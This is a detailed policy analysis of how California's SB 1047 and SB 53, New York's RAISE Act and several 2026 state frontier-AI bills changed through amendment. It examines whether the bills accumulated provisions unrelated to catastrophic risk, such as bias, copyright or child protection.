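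Anthropic had asked for many of these changes in a letter in July. It wanted the state to punish developers mainly when harm had occurred or was imminent, and it wanted courts to treat a good safety protocol as evidence of reasonable care. It also asked legislators to abolish the Division, narrow the whistleblower section, and delete the pricing rule and the customer checks, which it considered outside developer safety. A company lobbying for a weaker bill was thus judging provisions by subject in much the same way as the critics. Wiener removed the pricing rule and the Division but kept the customer checks. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it.

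The Division was removed, but three of its functions passed to the Government Operations Agency, which would update the computing thresholds, issue safety guidance and write rules for auditors. Those rules would be binding, whereas the Division could have issued only guidance for auditors. The board grew from five members to nine and had to approve the agency's regulations. *From the New World* therefore had some basis for complaining that the Division had gone "in name only". But the power to charge developers fees disappeared, as did the emergency guidance, the open-source committee and the monitoring of AI markets. These count as removals, while the three surviving functions count as a transfer. Some critics feared how either kind of regulator might later use its powers, but that concern is separate from what the bill contained.

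Wiener also dropped the penalty of perjury. Developers would still send the state a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer, but ordinary law on false documents would apply to it. Opponents had portrayed the original version as a threat to imprison engineers for honest mistakes. The change made the provision less severe without changing its subject.

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" had more legal weight. Under the earlier wording, a developer's protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the developer had to justify confidence in a result. Reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law, requires the precautions that a reasonable person would have taken. If a company ran the best available tests for weapons capabilities and they all missed a dangerous skill, the state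 could argue under the old standard that the tests had never been good enough to provide assurance. Under the new one, the company would have a strong defence, because no reasonable developer could have done better.

The final text listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken enough care, including the quality of its safety protocol and how that protocol compared with those of similar developers. None was conclusive on its own. California law already made people liable for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, so a supporter could say the new standard applied existing law to frontier models. A sceptic could reply that the bill's central duty therefore added little to existing law.

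Fines became smaller and harder to impose. The April version capped them at 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The final version kept the percentages but applied them only to the cost of the computing power used in training. If a company had spent $100 million on computing and another $50 million on data and equipment, the cap for a first violation would have fallen from $15 million to $10 million. The final version also allowed fines only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred.

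A few of the August changes made the bill stricter for developers. They would have to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, whereas the earlier version had required them to send these to the Division. Wiener also narrowed an exception for publicly available information to cover only what an ordinary person could reasonably find, so a model that assembled obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon would not qualify. By contrast, anyone who spent less than $10 million on retraining an existing covered model would not count as its "developer" under the bill.

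The August amendments fit the lobbying explanation better than the coalition one. A committee adopted them, and several matched requests in a company's letter. Encode Justice was recruiting actors to support the bill in the same period, yet the final version contains no rule on digital copies of a performer's voice or face, and nothing for copyright owners. As in the February version, the word "deepfakes" appears only in an official summary of existing law at the front of the bill.

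Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, even though it had been narrowed. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article on the bill, gives the final counts as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, which differ slightly from Astral Codex Ten's. Wiener may have made the concessions more for Newsom than for his colleagues, which would explain why they were so large when the Senate had already passed the bill almost unanimously.

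### CalCompute and the word "equitable"

CalCompute, a public computing cluster, was in every version of the bill. The February version would have required the Department of Technology to hire consultants to create the cluster, which would focus primarily on research into the safe deployment of large models and on "fostering equitable innovation". Wiener said in his announcement that startups, researchers and community groups would be able to use it. The CalCompute provisions would not have taken effect until the legislature funded them in a budget.

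The final text replaced the consultants with a 14-member consortium and gave it until January 2026 to produce a plan. The plan had to advance AI that was "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". A critic looking for bias provisions in SB 1047 would probably start with that phrase.

CalCompute's terms include nothing on algorithmic discrimination. One use of "equitable" in the final text clearly refers to access to computing power, since the consortium had to enable equitable innovation "by expanding access to computational resources". Large companies could afford those resources, while universities and startups couldn't. No developer would have had to test a model for bias, and nobody could have sued because CalCompute's plan was inequitable. The equity aim would have bound only the planners of an unfunded public programme, so it is not a bias provision, and CalCompute remains classified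 as an adjacent public programme, bundled at introduction.

The details of the rewrite are a better argument for accretion. The June analysis still describes the original plan for consultants from laboratories, universities, professional associations and the private sector. The final text made several new groups eligible for the consortium, including labour organizations representing affected workers, ethicists and consumer rights advocates. Some of the consortium's duties were ones that a union representing state workers could have proposed. It had to recommend "equitable pathways" into the technology workforce and ways to give priority to the state's existing public employees. It also had to obey labour law, which already applied to it.

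Amendments gave labour and consumer interests a place in CalCompute, the bill's one public project. This resembles the extra goals that Klein says liberal governments attach to public projects.

The small set of new conditions on the public programme counts as accretion if each condition is treated as a provision, because they were added after the bill's introduction and served purposes unrelated to catastrophic risk. They gave no one power over AI developers. The board that would approve the safety regulations had places reserved for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, but none for unions or consumer groups. If only duties on private parties count as provisions, SB 1047 acquired nothing unrelated to catastrophic risk.

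It is also unclear whether anyone traded votes for these terms. The Senate Judiciary Committee had already recorded support from labour organizations in April, before the rewrite, so the terms did not win that support, though Wiener may have added them to reward or keep it. Or legislators may simply have been working out who should run a public facility, which the original plan had left vague. Wiener included CalCompute again in his bill the following year, so its supporters evidently still wanted it.

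### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom criticized the bill for covering models based on their size and cost. He argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that SB 1047 did not consider whether a system was operating in a high-risk environment, making critical decisions or using sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on better evidence about how AI systems were developing.

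Some members of Congress had complained that the bill neglected discrimination and other existing harms. The veto could be read as the same complaint, since the high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data it mentions are the usual concerns of laws on automated decision systems. Under such a law, a small model that ranks patients for treatment would get close scrutiny, while a much larger one that helps people write code might get very little.

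Newsom's two objections to SB 1047 have different remedies. Lawmakers could address his concern that small models can also cause catastrophes by covering more models and keeping the bill's subject. Making duties depend on how people use a system, as he also wanted, would take a different kind of law, which would relieve large developers of some duties and impose new ones on hospitals, banks and employers. He thought the bill covered too much as well as too little, so it is only partly right to say he wanted a broader bill, and he didn't ask Wiener to add a bias section to the existing text.

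Newsom's point about small models was correct for the final bill. The state could update the computing threshold each year, but only the legislature could change the $100 million floor, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. A cheap model with expert knowledge of pathogens would have been outside the bill, however dangerous it was. The February and April versions would have done somewhat better, because they covered models that matched a frontier model's general performance with less computing. Legislators removed that clause after critics complained that it was too broad. But a narrowly specialized model might have failed the general performance test, so keeping the clause would have met only part of his objection.

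It is hard to know how much the stated reasons influenced Newsom's veto. He was under pressure from technology companies and prominent California Democrats, and a governor who wanted to reject the bill could have found other defects in it. His next step better indicates what he thought the state should regulate. He convened a working group to design a policy framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The group's name, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, kept the category of models that his veto message had criticized, and the group's work informed the next bill.

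## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, version by version

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2025. Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators change it, and she signed the rewritten law on March 27, 2026. Legislators added no duty on bias, copyright, consumer protection or children to either bill. They removed the outside audit requirements from both, and New York replaced most of the RAISE Act's text with SB 53's.

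SB 53 grew before it shrank, as the table shows.

| Version in 2025 | Added | Removed or reduced | Subject of the additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 7: introduced | Statement of intent to create safeguards for frontier models | | No operative provisions |
| February 27 | Whistleblower protection; CalCompute | | Supporting provision; adjacent public programme |
| March 27 and May 23 | Ban on contracts that silence employees; protection for reports to a supervisor | CalCompute's planning group dissolves after its report | Supporting provisions |
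| July 8 | Published safety protocols; transparency reports; incident reports; a civil penalty of unstated size | Whistleblower section covers large developers only | Catastrophic-risk duties and supporting provisions |
| July 17 | Annual outside audits from 2030; capability thresholds; 24-hour emergency reports; disclosure of shutdown ability | Developers below $100 million in revenue | Catastrophic-risk duties and supporting provisions |
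| September 2 and 5 | Basic reports from every frontier developer; lower casualty threshold | Audits; shutdown disclosure; most whistleblower coverage; public reports on internal use; maximum fine cut from $10 million to $1 million | Catastrophic-risk duties and supporting provisions |

### From placeholder to whistleblower bill

The January version of SB 53 placed no duty on anyone. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reprints the legislature's digest of each version. The first digest contains only a declaration that the legislature intended to create safeguards for frontier models and build the state's capacity to use AI, possibly drawing on the findings of Newsom's working group, which had not yet finished its report.

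This placeholder complicates the timing codes. If "present at introduction" means January 7, every provision in SB 53 would be coded as added by amendment, even those Wiener carried over from SB 1047. It makes more sense to treat February 27, when he filed the first working text, as the introduction, and to use the January declaration as evidence of the bill's purpose.

The February text contained whistleblower protection and CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. A developer could not punish an employee for telling the Attorney General about a "critical risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The text did not require developers to look for such a risk, write a safety plan or publish anything. The Senate passed this modest bill 37 to 0 on May 28, according to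 LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### The July expansion

The working group published its final report in June, and on July 8 Wiener amended the bill to include several of the report's recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, describes the new duties. Anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a safety and security protocol, publish a transparency report with each new model, and tell the Attorney General about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

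A developer had to explain whether and how it tested for catastrophic risk, what it did to reduce the risk, and how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. If it released a model that posed a catastrophic risk, it had to publish its reasons for doing so. These provisions did not set a required level of safety, whereas SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of this kind.

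The committee then made the bill stricter. From 2030, developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they were following their own protocols. The committee chose that date to give an auditing industry time to develop. Developers would also have to define the capability levels they considered dangerous, disclose whether they could shut a model down, and report within 24 hours any incident that posed an imminent threat. To spare startups, the committee limited the duties to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

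The same committee had proposed audits for SB 1047 a year earlier, and both times it added more oversight of catastrophic risk instead of a consumer duty.

A critic could still call the July expansion accretion. The Senate had unanimously passed a bill whose official subject was "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". The Assembly turned it into regulation of AI developers, and senators could then only accept or reject the new version. A senator who had supported only whistleblower protection had reason to complain about the process.

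The new provisions were closely related to the bill's original purpose. The January declaration had promised safeguards for frontier models and named the working group as a likely source. The February whistleblower section already depended on a definition of mass-casualty risk. The duties added in July were milder versions of the safety protocols, incident reports and audits in SB 1047. The expansion was in effect a return to that bill's subject, without its duty of reasonable care, customer checks or supervisory board.

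The July amendments show that a bill can change greatly after one chamber has passed it. Supporters of a bias or copyright clause could have used the same opportunity, and the bill had already passed the Senate without opposition. According to Gilbert's account of riders, a popular bill late in the session is a good place to attach an unrelated measure, but nobody managed to attach one here.

### The September cuts

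The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved SB 53 with amendments on August 29, 11 to 1, and the September 2 version no longer required audits. The Assembly rewrote much of the rest on September 5, a week before the final votes. A second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for September 11, lists the cuts since July and says they were made "to address opposition concerns".

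Some of these cuts are easy to miss because they are in the definitions. Suppose hackers steal a frontier model's weights, the numerical parameters set by training, but have not yet harmed anyone with them. Under the July 8 text, the company would have had to report the theft within 15 days. Under the final law, it must report the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The state may therefore learn of a theft only after someone has been hurt or killed, which substantially weakens a law meant to provide early warning.

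The legislature also reduced whistleblower protection. The July version covered all employees of a large developer and restricted agreements that would silence its contractors. The final version covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who works on billing and finds evidence that a model is dangerous doesn't qualify. California's general whistleblower law could still protect her if she reported a violation of law, but not if she reported a danger that was legal.

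Developers no longer have to publish their assessments of risks from models they use internally, but instead send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The Attorney General lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer, and the Department of Technology will instead recommend changes to the legislature each year. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the final revenue threshold of $500 million.

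A few changes made the law broader. The casualty threshold fell from more than 100 people to more than 50, so developers must consider somewhat smaller disasters. The July amendments had exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue, but the final law requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about its models and report critical incidents. However, the civil penalty in section 22757.15 applies only to large frontier developers, so a small company that ignores these duties would break the law but would not face a fine under that section.

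The final text also requires a large developer to "comply with" its published framework, a phrase missing from the July 8 version's main duty. The law leaves the choice of precautions to the company, so a company must have outside experts test each model for weapons capabilities only if it promised those tests in its framework. If it then skips them, the Attorney General can seek a penalty.

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed to the amended version by 29 to 8 the next day. No senator had opposed the bill in the first Senate vote, but that version contained no safety duties, so the increase in opposition doesn't mean that the September cuts reduced support.

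The timing fits the lobbying explanation better than vote buying. Legislators cut duties just before the votes, in response to opponents. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) still lists the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, among the opponents as of September 9, though the Assembly committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

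The same caution applies to supporters. In its letter in the same Senate analysis, the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, still praised the Attorney General's power to redefine covered developers, even though the attached version had removed it. We therefore can't tell from the endorsements on an official list which clause in a week-old amendment won over which group.

SB 53 shows that a broad coalition can support a frontier-safety bill without each member adding a provision on its own subject. Its supporters included the state labour federation, the service workers' union SEIU, Common Sense Media and the Children's Advocacy Institute. The unions could count three of the 14 seats on CalCompute's planning group, and whistleblower protection, as gains. The two children's organizations supported the bill even though it had no provision about children.

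### RAISE before it reached the governor

In New York, the deepest cuts came in two rounds, one before the legislature passed the bill and one after the governor signed it.

| Provision | March 27, 2025: introduced | June 2025: passed, then signed December 19 | March 27, 2026: amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties or damage covered | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | Same | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
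| Who carries the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Same | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Duty to implement safeguards; ban on unreasonably risky deployment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
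| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Dedicated AI office | No | No | Yes, in the Department of Financial Services |
| Ownership disclosure and charges on developers | No | No | Yes |

As introduced, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was stricter than any version of SB 53. Section 1421 required a large developer to write a safety and security protocol, implement "appropriate safeguards" against critical harm, and hold back any model that would create an unreasonable risk of that harm. An outside auditor had to check the developer's compliance every year. A company planning to train its first frontier model had to publish a protocol before it started.

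Section 1422 protected employees who reported a serious danger, even if the developer had broken no law. It also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk, and a court could award an employee up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. These are supporting provisions, since they help the state find out whether a developer has ignored a danger.

One clause in the introduced RAISE bill, section 1423, came close to consumer protection. It would have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability under the law to someone else in exchange for access to its products, expressly including terms in standard-form contracts that customers can't negotiate. A company could not, for example, have used its terms of service to make users pay for its violations of RAISE. The clause would have protected customers, but its apparent purpose was to keep developers from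 escaping the safety duties, so it is more reasonable to code it as supporting those duties than as a consumer provision. It was no longer in the bill by June.

The amended version passed the Senate on June 12, 2025. That text, also published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contains neither the audits nor the whistleblower section. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, attributes both removals to the 2026 amendments. But according to the March 2026 law, the bill Hochul signed in December was S. 6953-B, which is the June text. Legislators had therefore dropped both provisions six months before she signed the bill, so her chapter amendments did not remove them.

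The June text also made it harder to hold a developer responsible for what someone else did with its model. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to help design a biological weapon. Under the introduced bill, the resulting deaths counted as the developer's critical harm if its activities had made the attack substantially easier or more likely. The June text instead required the state to show that those activities were a substantial factor, that the attack was a reasonably foreseeable result, and that better design, security or safety protocols could have prevented or reduced the harm.

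The new flat caps raised the maximum fine for developers that had spent less than $200 million on training and lowered it for those that had spent more, with the largest reductions for the biggest spenders. The $10 million cap for a first violation equals 5 percent of $200 million, and the $30 million cap equals 15 percent, so a company that had spent exactly $200 million would have faced the same maximum under both versions. The first-violation maximum would have risen from $6 million to $10 million for a company that had spent $120 million, and fallen from $50 million to $10 million for one that had spent $1 billion.

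Gounardes was the only senator named on the introduced bill, and there were 13 by June. Some may have joined because the bill had become narrower, though the printed text doesn't show when each signed on. Legislators also added a requirement to the June version that developers send their protocols and incident reports to the state's homeland security division as well as the Attorney General. This was another supporting provision, since emergency officials could obviously use those reports.

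### Hochul's conditions

According to the law firm Davis Polk, Hochul signed the June text on December 19, 2025, on the condition that chapter amendments would bring it closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her approval memorandum, in which she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" and wrote that she and the legislature had agreed on clarifications.

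The clarifications came in a chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which repealed the whole article Hochul had signed and replaced it with a new one under the same name. The Senate passed the amendment on January 28, 2026 and the Assembly on March 11, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year after California's law.

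Most of the new article came from SB 53. It uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same revenue threshold and the same ten topics for a developer's safety framework. Some of the legislative findings also follow California's almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the required frameworks and transparency reports identical. They are very nearly so, but New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California requires only a description of its approach.

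New York also kept some stricter reporting rules. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states ask large developers for a summary of risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A developer can choose that schedule in California but needs the state's agreement in New York.

The largest loss in the amendments was the duty to act safely. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives expert-level help with a dangerous pathogen, but its published framework allows release if staff monitor how customers use it. Under the law Hochul signed in December, the Attorney General could have argued that monitoring was not an appropriate safeguard and that the release created an unreasonable risk, and she could have asked a court to stop it. Under the amended law, a developer that follows its framework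 and describes the risk truthfully has probably complied. The section on violations also no longer provides for injunctions, and it cuts the maximum fines by 90%.

Legislators also dropped the separate rule for distilled models, which are smaller models trained with the help of a larger one. The December law covered a distilled model if its training had cost more than $5 million in computing power. The amended law covers it only if it passes the 10^26 threshold, which a much smaller model may never do. But legislators also deleted the requirement that a frontier model's final training run cost more than $100 million, which will bring more models under the law as computing becomes cheaper.

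### Whether the amendments gutted RAISE

Supporters of the original bill have good grounds for saying that these changes gutted it. When it passed the Senate, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, asked whether parents would let a child "ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags". The June bill required developers to have adequate safeguards, the equivalent of those seatbelts. The amended law drops that duty and instead requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. If a company writes a weak policy, the state has little power to make it write a better one.

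The final law may deserve a less severe verdict. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* considers the safety plan requirement the core of the law, and that requirement survived. A public framework also gives the state something definite to enforce. Under the June text, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court, with few precedents, that a safeguard was inappropriate or a risk unreasonable. Proving that a company skipped a test it had promised to run should be easier.

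"Gutted" is therefore a fair description of the changes to the power to stop a dangerous release, but it exaggerates the changes to the disclosure rules. The state will learn more about some matters than it would have under the June text, because large developers must send it regular summaries of risks from models they use internally, and frontier developers too small for the heavier duties must publish basic reports and disclose incidents.

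Hochul's stated reason, the bill's lack of specificity, explains some of the cuts better than others. Phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" and "unreasonable risk" are vague, so a governor who wanted specific obligations might well replace them with a list of topics and documents. But vagueness doesn't explain why the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. It also didn't require New York to drop its deployment ban, because legislators could have defined an unreasonable risk more precisely. Matching California explains more of the changes, since companies could prepare much the same framework for both states, but it doesn't explain the lack of whistleblower protection. California protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, and New York did not restore its own protection when it copied the rest of the law.

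Hochul used her bargaining power to change how strict the RAISE Act was, which matters more for the claim that catastrophic-risk bills pick up unrelated provisions. She could have refused to sign without a clause on bias or child safety, but in her memorandum she objected that the bill's obligations were already too broad. The resulting changes narrowed the bill and made three additions that California had not made.

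### What New York added

The amended law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that supervises banks and insurers. The office will receive incident reports and risk summaries, publish an annual report from 2028, and make rules under the law. It takes over much of the role that the June text gave to the homeland security division. Cooley notes that the department already handles cyber incident reports from the companies it regulates. The office is a supporting provision, because the reports can reduce risk only if someone reads them.

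Section 1428 requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement must give the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or has done so at any time in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners with at least 50 percent. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if important information changes.

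This section is the hardest of New York's additions to classify. Contact details help officials reach the right person in an emergency, and a list of owners could reveal that a hostile government controls a developer. The names of people who sold their shares four years ago have much less to do with preventing a biological attack. That part looks more like ordinary financial regulation, perhaps because of the agency that will administer it. I would code the section as a supporting provision because it identifies the companies that must meet the safety duties, but a critic could reasonably count the ownership list as accretion.

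Even if we count the addition as the critic does, it doesn't cover any of the subjects that opponents of these bills usually predict, and it does nothing for job applicants, artists, consumers or children. It is also weak evidence of vote trading, since no obvious group of voters had been asking for the names of former shareholders in AI companies.

The same section requires large developers to pay pro rata shares of the office's operating costs. This is also a supporting provision because it funds the oversight. California's original SB 1047 would similarly have let its Frontier Model Division charge developers fees, but Wiener dropped that power in August 2024. New York did not restore the audits that its own first draft had required.

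RAISE never included a public computing cluster. New York was already building one, Empire AI, under a separate law, so section 1426 only exempts the consortium that runs it. California combined safety duties and public computing in one bill by choice, since New York pursued them in separate laws.

### Searching the two laws

A search of the enacted SB 53 in AGORA's copy, and of sections 1420 to 1428 of the amended RAISE Act, which contain its definitions, duties and penalties, gives these results:

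| Subject | SB 53 | RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination or bias | No duty. "Equitable" appears in Government Code section 11546.8(b) and (f)(2)(E), about CalCompute | No duty |
| Copyright | No duty. "Property" includes intangible property in Business and Professions Code section 22757.11(l) | No duty. Same definition of "property" in section 1420(13) |
| Consumer protection | No duty. Consumers appear in finding 1(e), and consumer advocates in Government Code section 11546.8(g)(3) | No duty |
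| Children | No mention | No mention |

SB 53's reference to consumer advocates concerns who can help plan CalCompute. The groups with reserved seats resemble those that legislators added to SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, but they were already in SB 53's text by July 8, 2025. A small addition to the first bill had become part of the standard CalCompute package in the second. Such terms can evidently return in the next bill after a veto, though they still place no duty on an AI developer.

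The definition of property wouldn't help a novelist whose books a company had used to train a model, even though a copyright is intangible property. Property damage counts under either law only if it meets the definition of catastrophic risk. The theft of more than a billion dollars' worth of trade secrets by a model acting on its own could qualify, but ordinary use of books as training data would not.

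The basic transparency report, required by section 22757.12(c)(1) of SB 53 and section 1421(3)(a) of RAISE, is a less obvious candidate for a consumer provision. It contains product details, such as a model's release date, that California's July 8 text and New York's June text did not require. If these details count as consumer information, each bill gained one consumer provision by amendment.

The report is easier to classify as a supporting provision for large developers, who must include their risk summaries, than for smaller ones, whose reports contain only the basic facts. Even if it is counted as a consumer provision that the bills picked up, it is one short disclosure rule in each law and gives customers no right to sue or receive compensation.

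The two results are also not fully independent, because New York decided to copy SB 53 and its final law was therefore likely to share California's omissions. New York's earlier drafts are better independent evidence, since Gounardes introduced RAISE more than three months before SB 53 had any safety duties. Those drafts also contained nothing on bias, copyright or children, although their safety protocols and definition of critical harm closely resembled parts of SB 1047.

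## Frontier bills with child-protection duties in 2026

In 2026, legislators in several states added child protection to the kind of bill that California and New York had enacted. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* reports that AI transparency bills in at least four states (Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah) covered both catastrophic harm and harm to children. These bills are the best state-level evidence for the critics' claim.

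The Utah, Nebraska and Illinois bills contained child-protection duties when introduced, so these duties were bundled in rather than added later. Pluribus's description of Tennessee's bill doesn't show when its child-protection duties were included. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, a frontier-safety law with no child-protection duties.

### Who had to write the plans

Utah Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required every large frontier developer to publish and follow a public safety plan on ten topics, nearly the same ones as in SB 53. Such a developer would have needed a separate child protection plan if it also ran a "covered chatbot". The bill defined this as a service that holds humanlike conversations with ordinary people, is likely to attract minors, and has at least a million monthly users.

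Under HB 286, a chatbot posed a child safety risk if a human who behaved the same way toward a minor would have intentionally or recklessly caused death, injury (including self-harm) or severe emotional distress. A chatbot that encouraged a fifteen-year-old's suicidal thoughts would probably meet that test.

The child plan had to cover seven topics, each with a counterpart among the ten in the safety plan. The safety plan's other three topics were the decision to release a model, the security of its weights, and its use inside the company. Like SB 53, the bill let each company choose its own precautions, so it didn't require age checks or parental controls.

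Introduced by Senators Storer and Bosn, Nebraska's LB 1083, the *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act* (Nebraska Legislature, 2026), would have required large frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a "public safety and child protection plan". Frontier developers would have had to address catastrophic risk in the plan, and chatbot providers child protection. Both would have had to cover four further topics, such as how the company responds to incidents.

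Nebraska's LB 1083 applied to many more companies than Utah's HB 286 because large chatbot providers did not have to be frontier developers. A company qualified if it offered a covered chatbot in Nebraska and had annual revenue of at least $25 million, a twentieth of the threshold for large frontier developers. Suppose a homework-help company has three million monthly users and $40 million in revenue, and rents its model from a large AI company. It would have had no duties under Utah's bill, but Nebraska's would have required it to write a child protection plan, publish a summary of its risk assessments before switching to a new model, and report incidents to the Attorney General.

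Illinois had two such bills. Representative Daniel Didech's HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, had the same single-plan requirement and $25 million threshold as Nebraska's bill. Its Senate counterpart, SB 3261, had the same title, definitions and planning duties.

The Illinois drafts have a gap that Nebraska's avoids. They required every large chatbot provider to assess child safety risks, but defined such a risk as one from a frontier developer's model in a chatbot "operated by the frontier developer". Read literally, they would have made a provider that was not a frontier developer publish a plan for a risk that, by definition, its chatbot could not pose. Utah's bill has the same definition without this problem, because it imposed duties only on frontier developers. The Illinois drafters may have extended the duties to more companies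 without adjusting the definition.

| | Utah HB 286 | Nebraska LB 1083 | Illinois HB 4705 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Separate safety and child plans | One joint plan | One joint plan |
| Who plans for child safety | Large frontier developers that run a covered chatbot | Chatbot providers with revenue of $25 million or more | Chatbot providers with revenue of $25 million or more |
| Who reports child incidents | Large frontier developers | Large chatbot providers | Large chatbot providers |
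| Deadline and recipient | 15 days, Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | 15 days, Attorney General | 15 days, Attorney General |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable catastrophic risk | No | No | Yes |
| Child duties at introduction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Which incidents companies had to report

All three states would have collected reports of critical safety incidents involving a frontier model (such as a loss of control that injured someone) and child safety incidents involving a chatbot's treatment of a minor.

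The bills set different thresholds for harm to a child. In Utah and Nebraska, severe emotional distress was enough. In Illinois, a company had to assess the risk of such distress but report only death or bodily injury. If a chatbot caused a teenager serious depression without physical injury, its provider would have had to tell the state in Nebraska but not in Illinois.

On catastrophic risk, these bills were in one respect stricter than SB 53, the California law they resembled. In any of the three states, a large frontier developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights by hackers, even if no one was hurt. SB 53 had the same rule until the September cuts. The sponsors had therefore not dropped safety duties to add child-protection ones, at least in the texts they filed.

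Utah's bill required critical safety reports only from large frontier developers, while the Nebraska and Illinois bills required them from frontier developers of every size. All three set a 24-hour deadline for telling the authorities about a critical incident that threatened someone's life, but none applied it to child safety incidents.

### Whether the child duties were unrelated

Most of the child duties count as unrelated provisions. A child safety incident could involve a single minor, which is far below the bills' threshold for a catastrophe. Nebraska's version applied to companies that had never trained a frontier model, so its child duties would have made sense even in a state with no interest in catastrophic risk.

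Utah's version is harder to classify. It applied only to companies that already had to write a safety plan, and a supporter could argue that a developer unable to stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm may also be unable to control a more dangerous model. But HB 286 covered any foundation model used in a covered chatbot, including one far too small to count as a frontier model, and the child plan had its own definition of risk. It is more reasonable to code the child plan as an unrelated provision, bundled at introduction.

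Child protection is not one of the subjects critics usually name. None of the plans had to address biased decisions or the use of copyrighted work. HB 286 contains the word "discriminate", but only in a ban on punishing employees who report dangers. LB 1083 is officially "relating to consumer protection", but that label covered the whole bill, including the rules on bioweapons, and the bill gave ordinary consumers no general protection against bad products or misleading prices. Critics can still fairly count these bills if they use "consumer protection" broadly enough to include child-safety rules for consumer chatbots.

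Utah and Nebraska both have single-subject rules, but these evidently did not deter sponsors from putting frontier models and children's chatbots together.

Comparing versions of each bill can miss provisions that a sponsor adds from one year's bill to the next. In 2025 Didech sponsored a frontier-safety bill, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 3506* calls the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act. His 2026 bill had child protection in its title. If the earlier bill dealt only with safety protocols, as its name suggests, Didech broadened his scope between the two bills. A critic could reasonably call that gradual accretion, although it happened before anyone had to bargain over the new text.

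### Why sponsors joined the subjects

According to the findings in LB 1083, industry experts had warned of "grave and catastrophic risks", and "recent events" had shown that AI systems could seriously endanger minors. Storer and Bosn presented both as reasons for more transparency from AI companies.

In Illinois, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen brought SB 3261 to a panel on AI as one of three measures that together aimed to protect children and reduce cybersecurity risks, according to Cutinello's report in The Daily Line.

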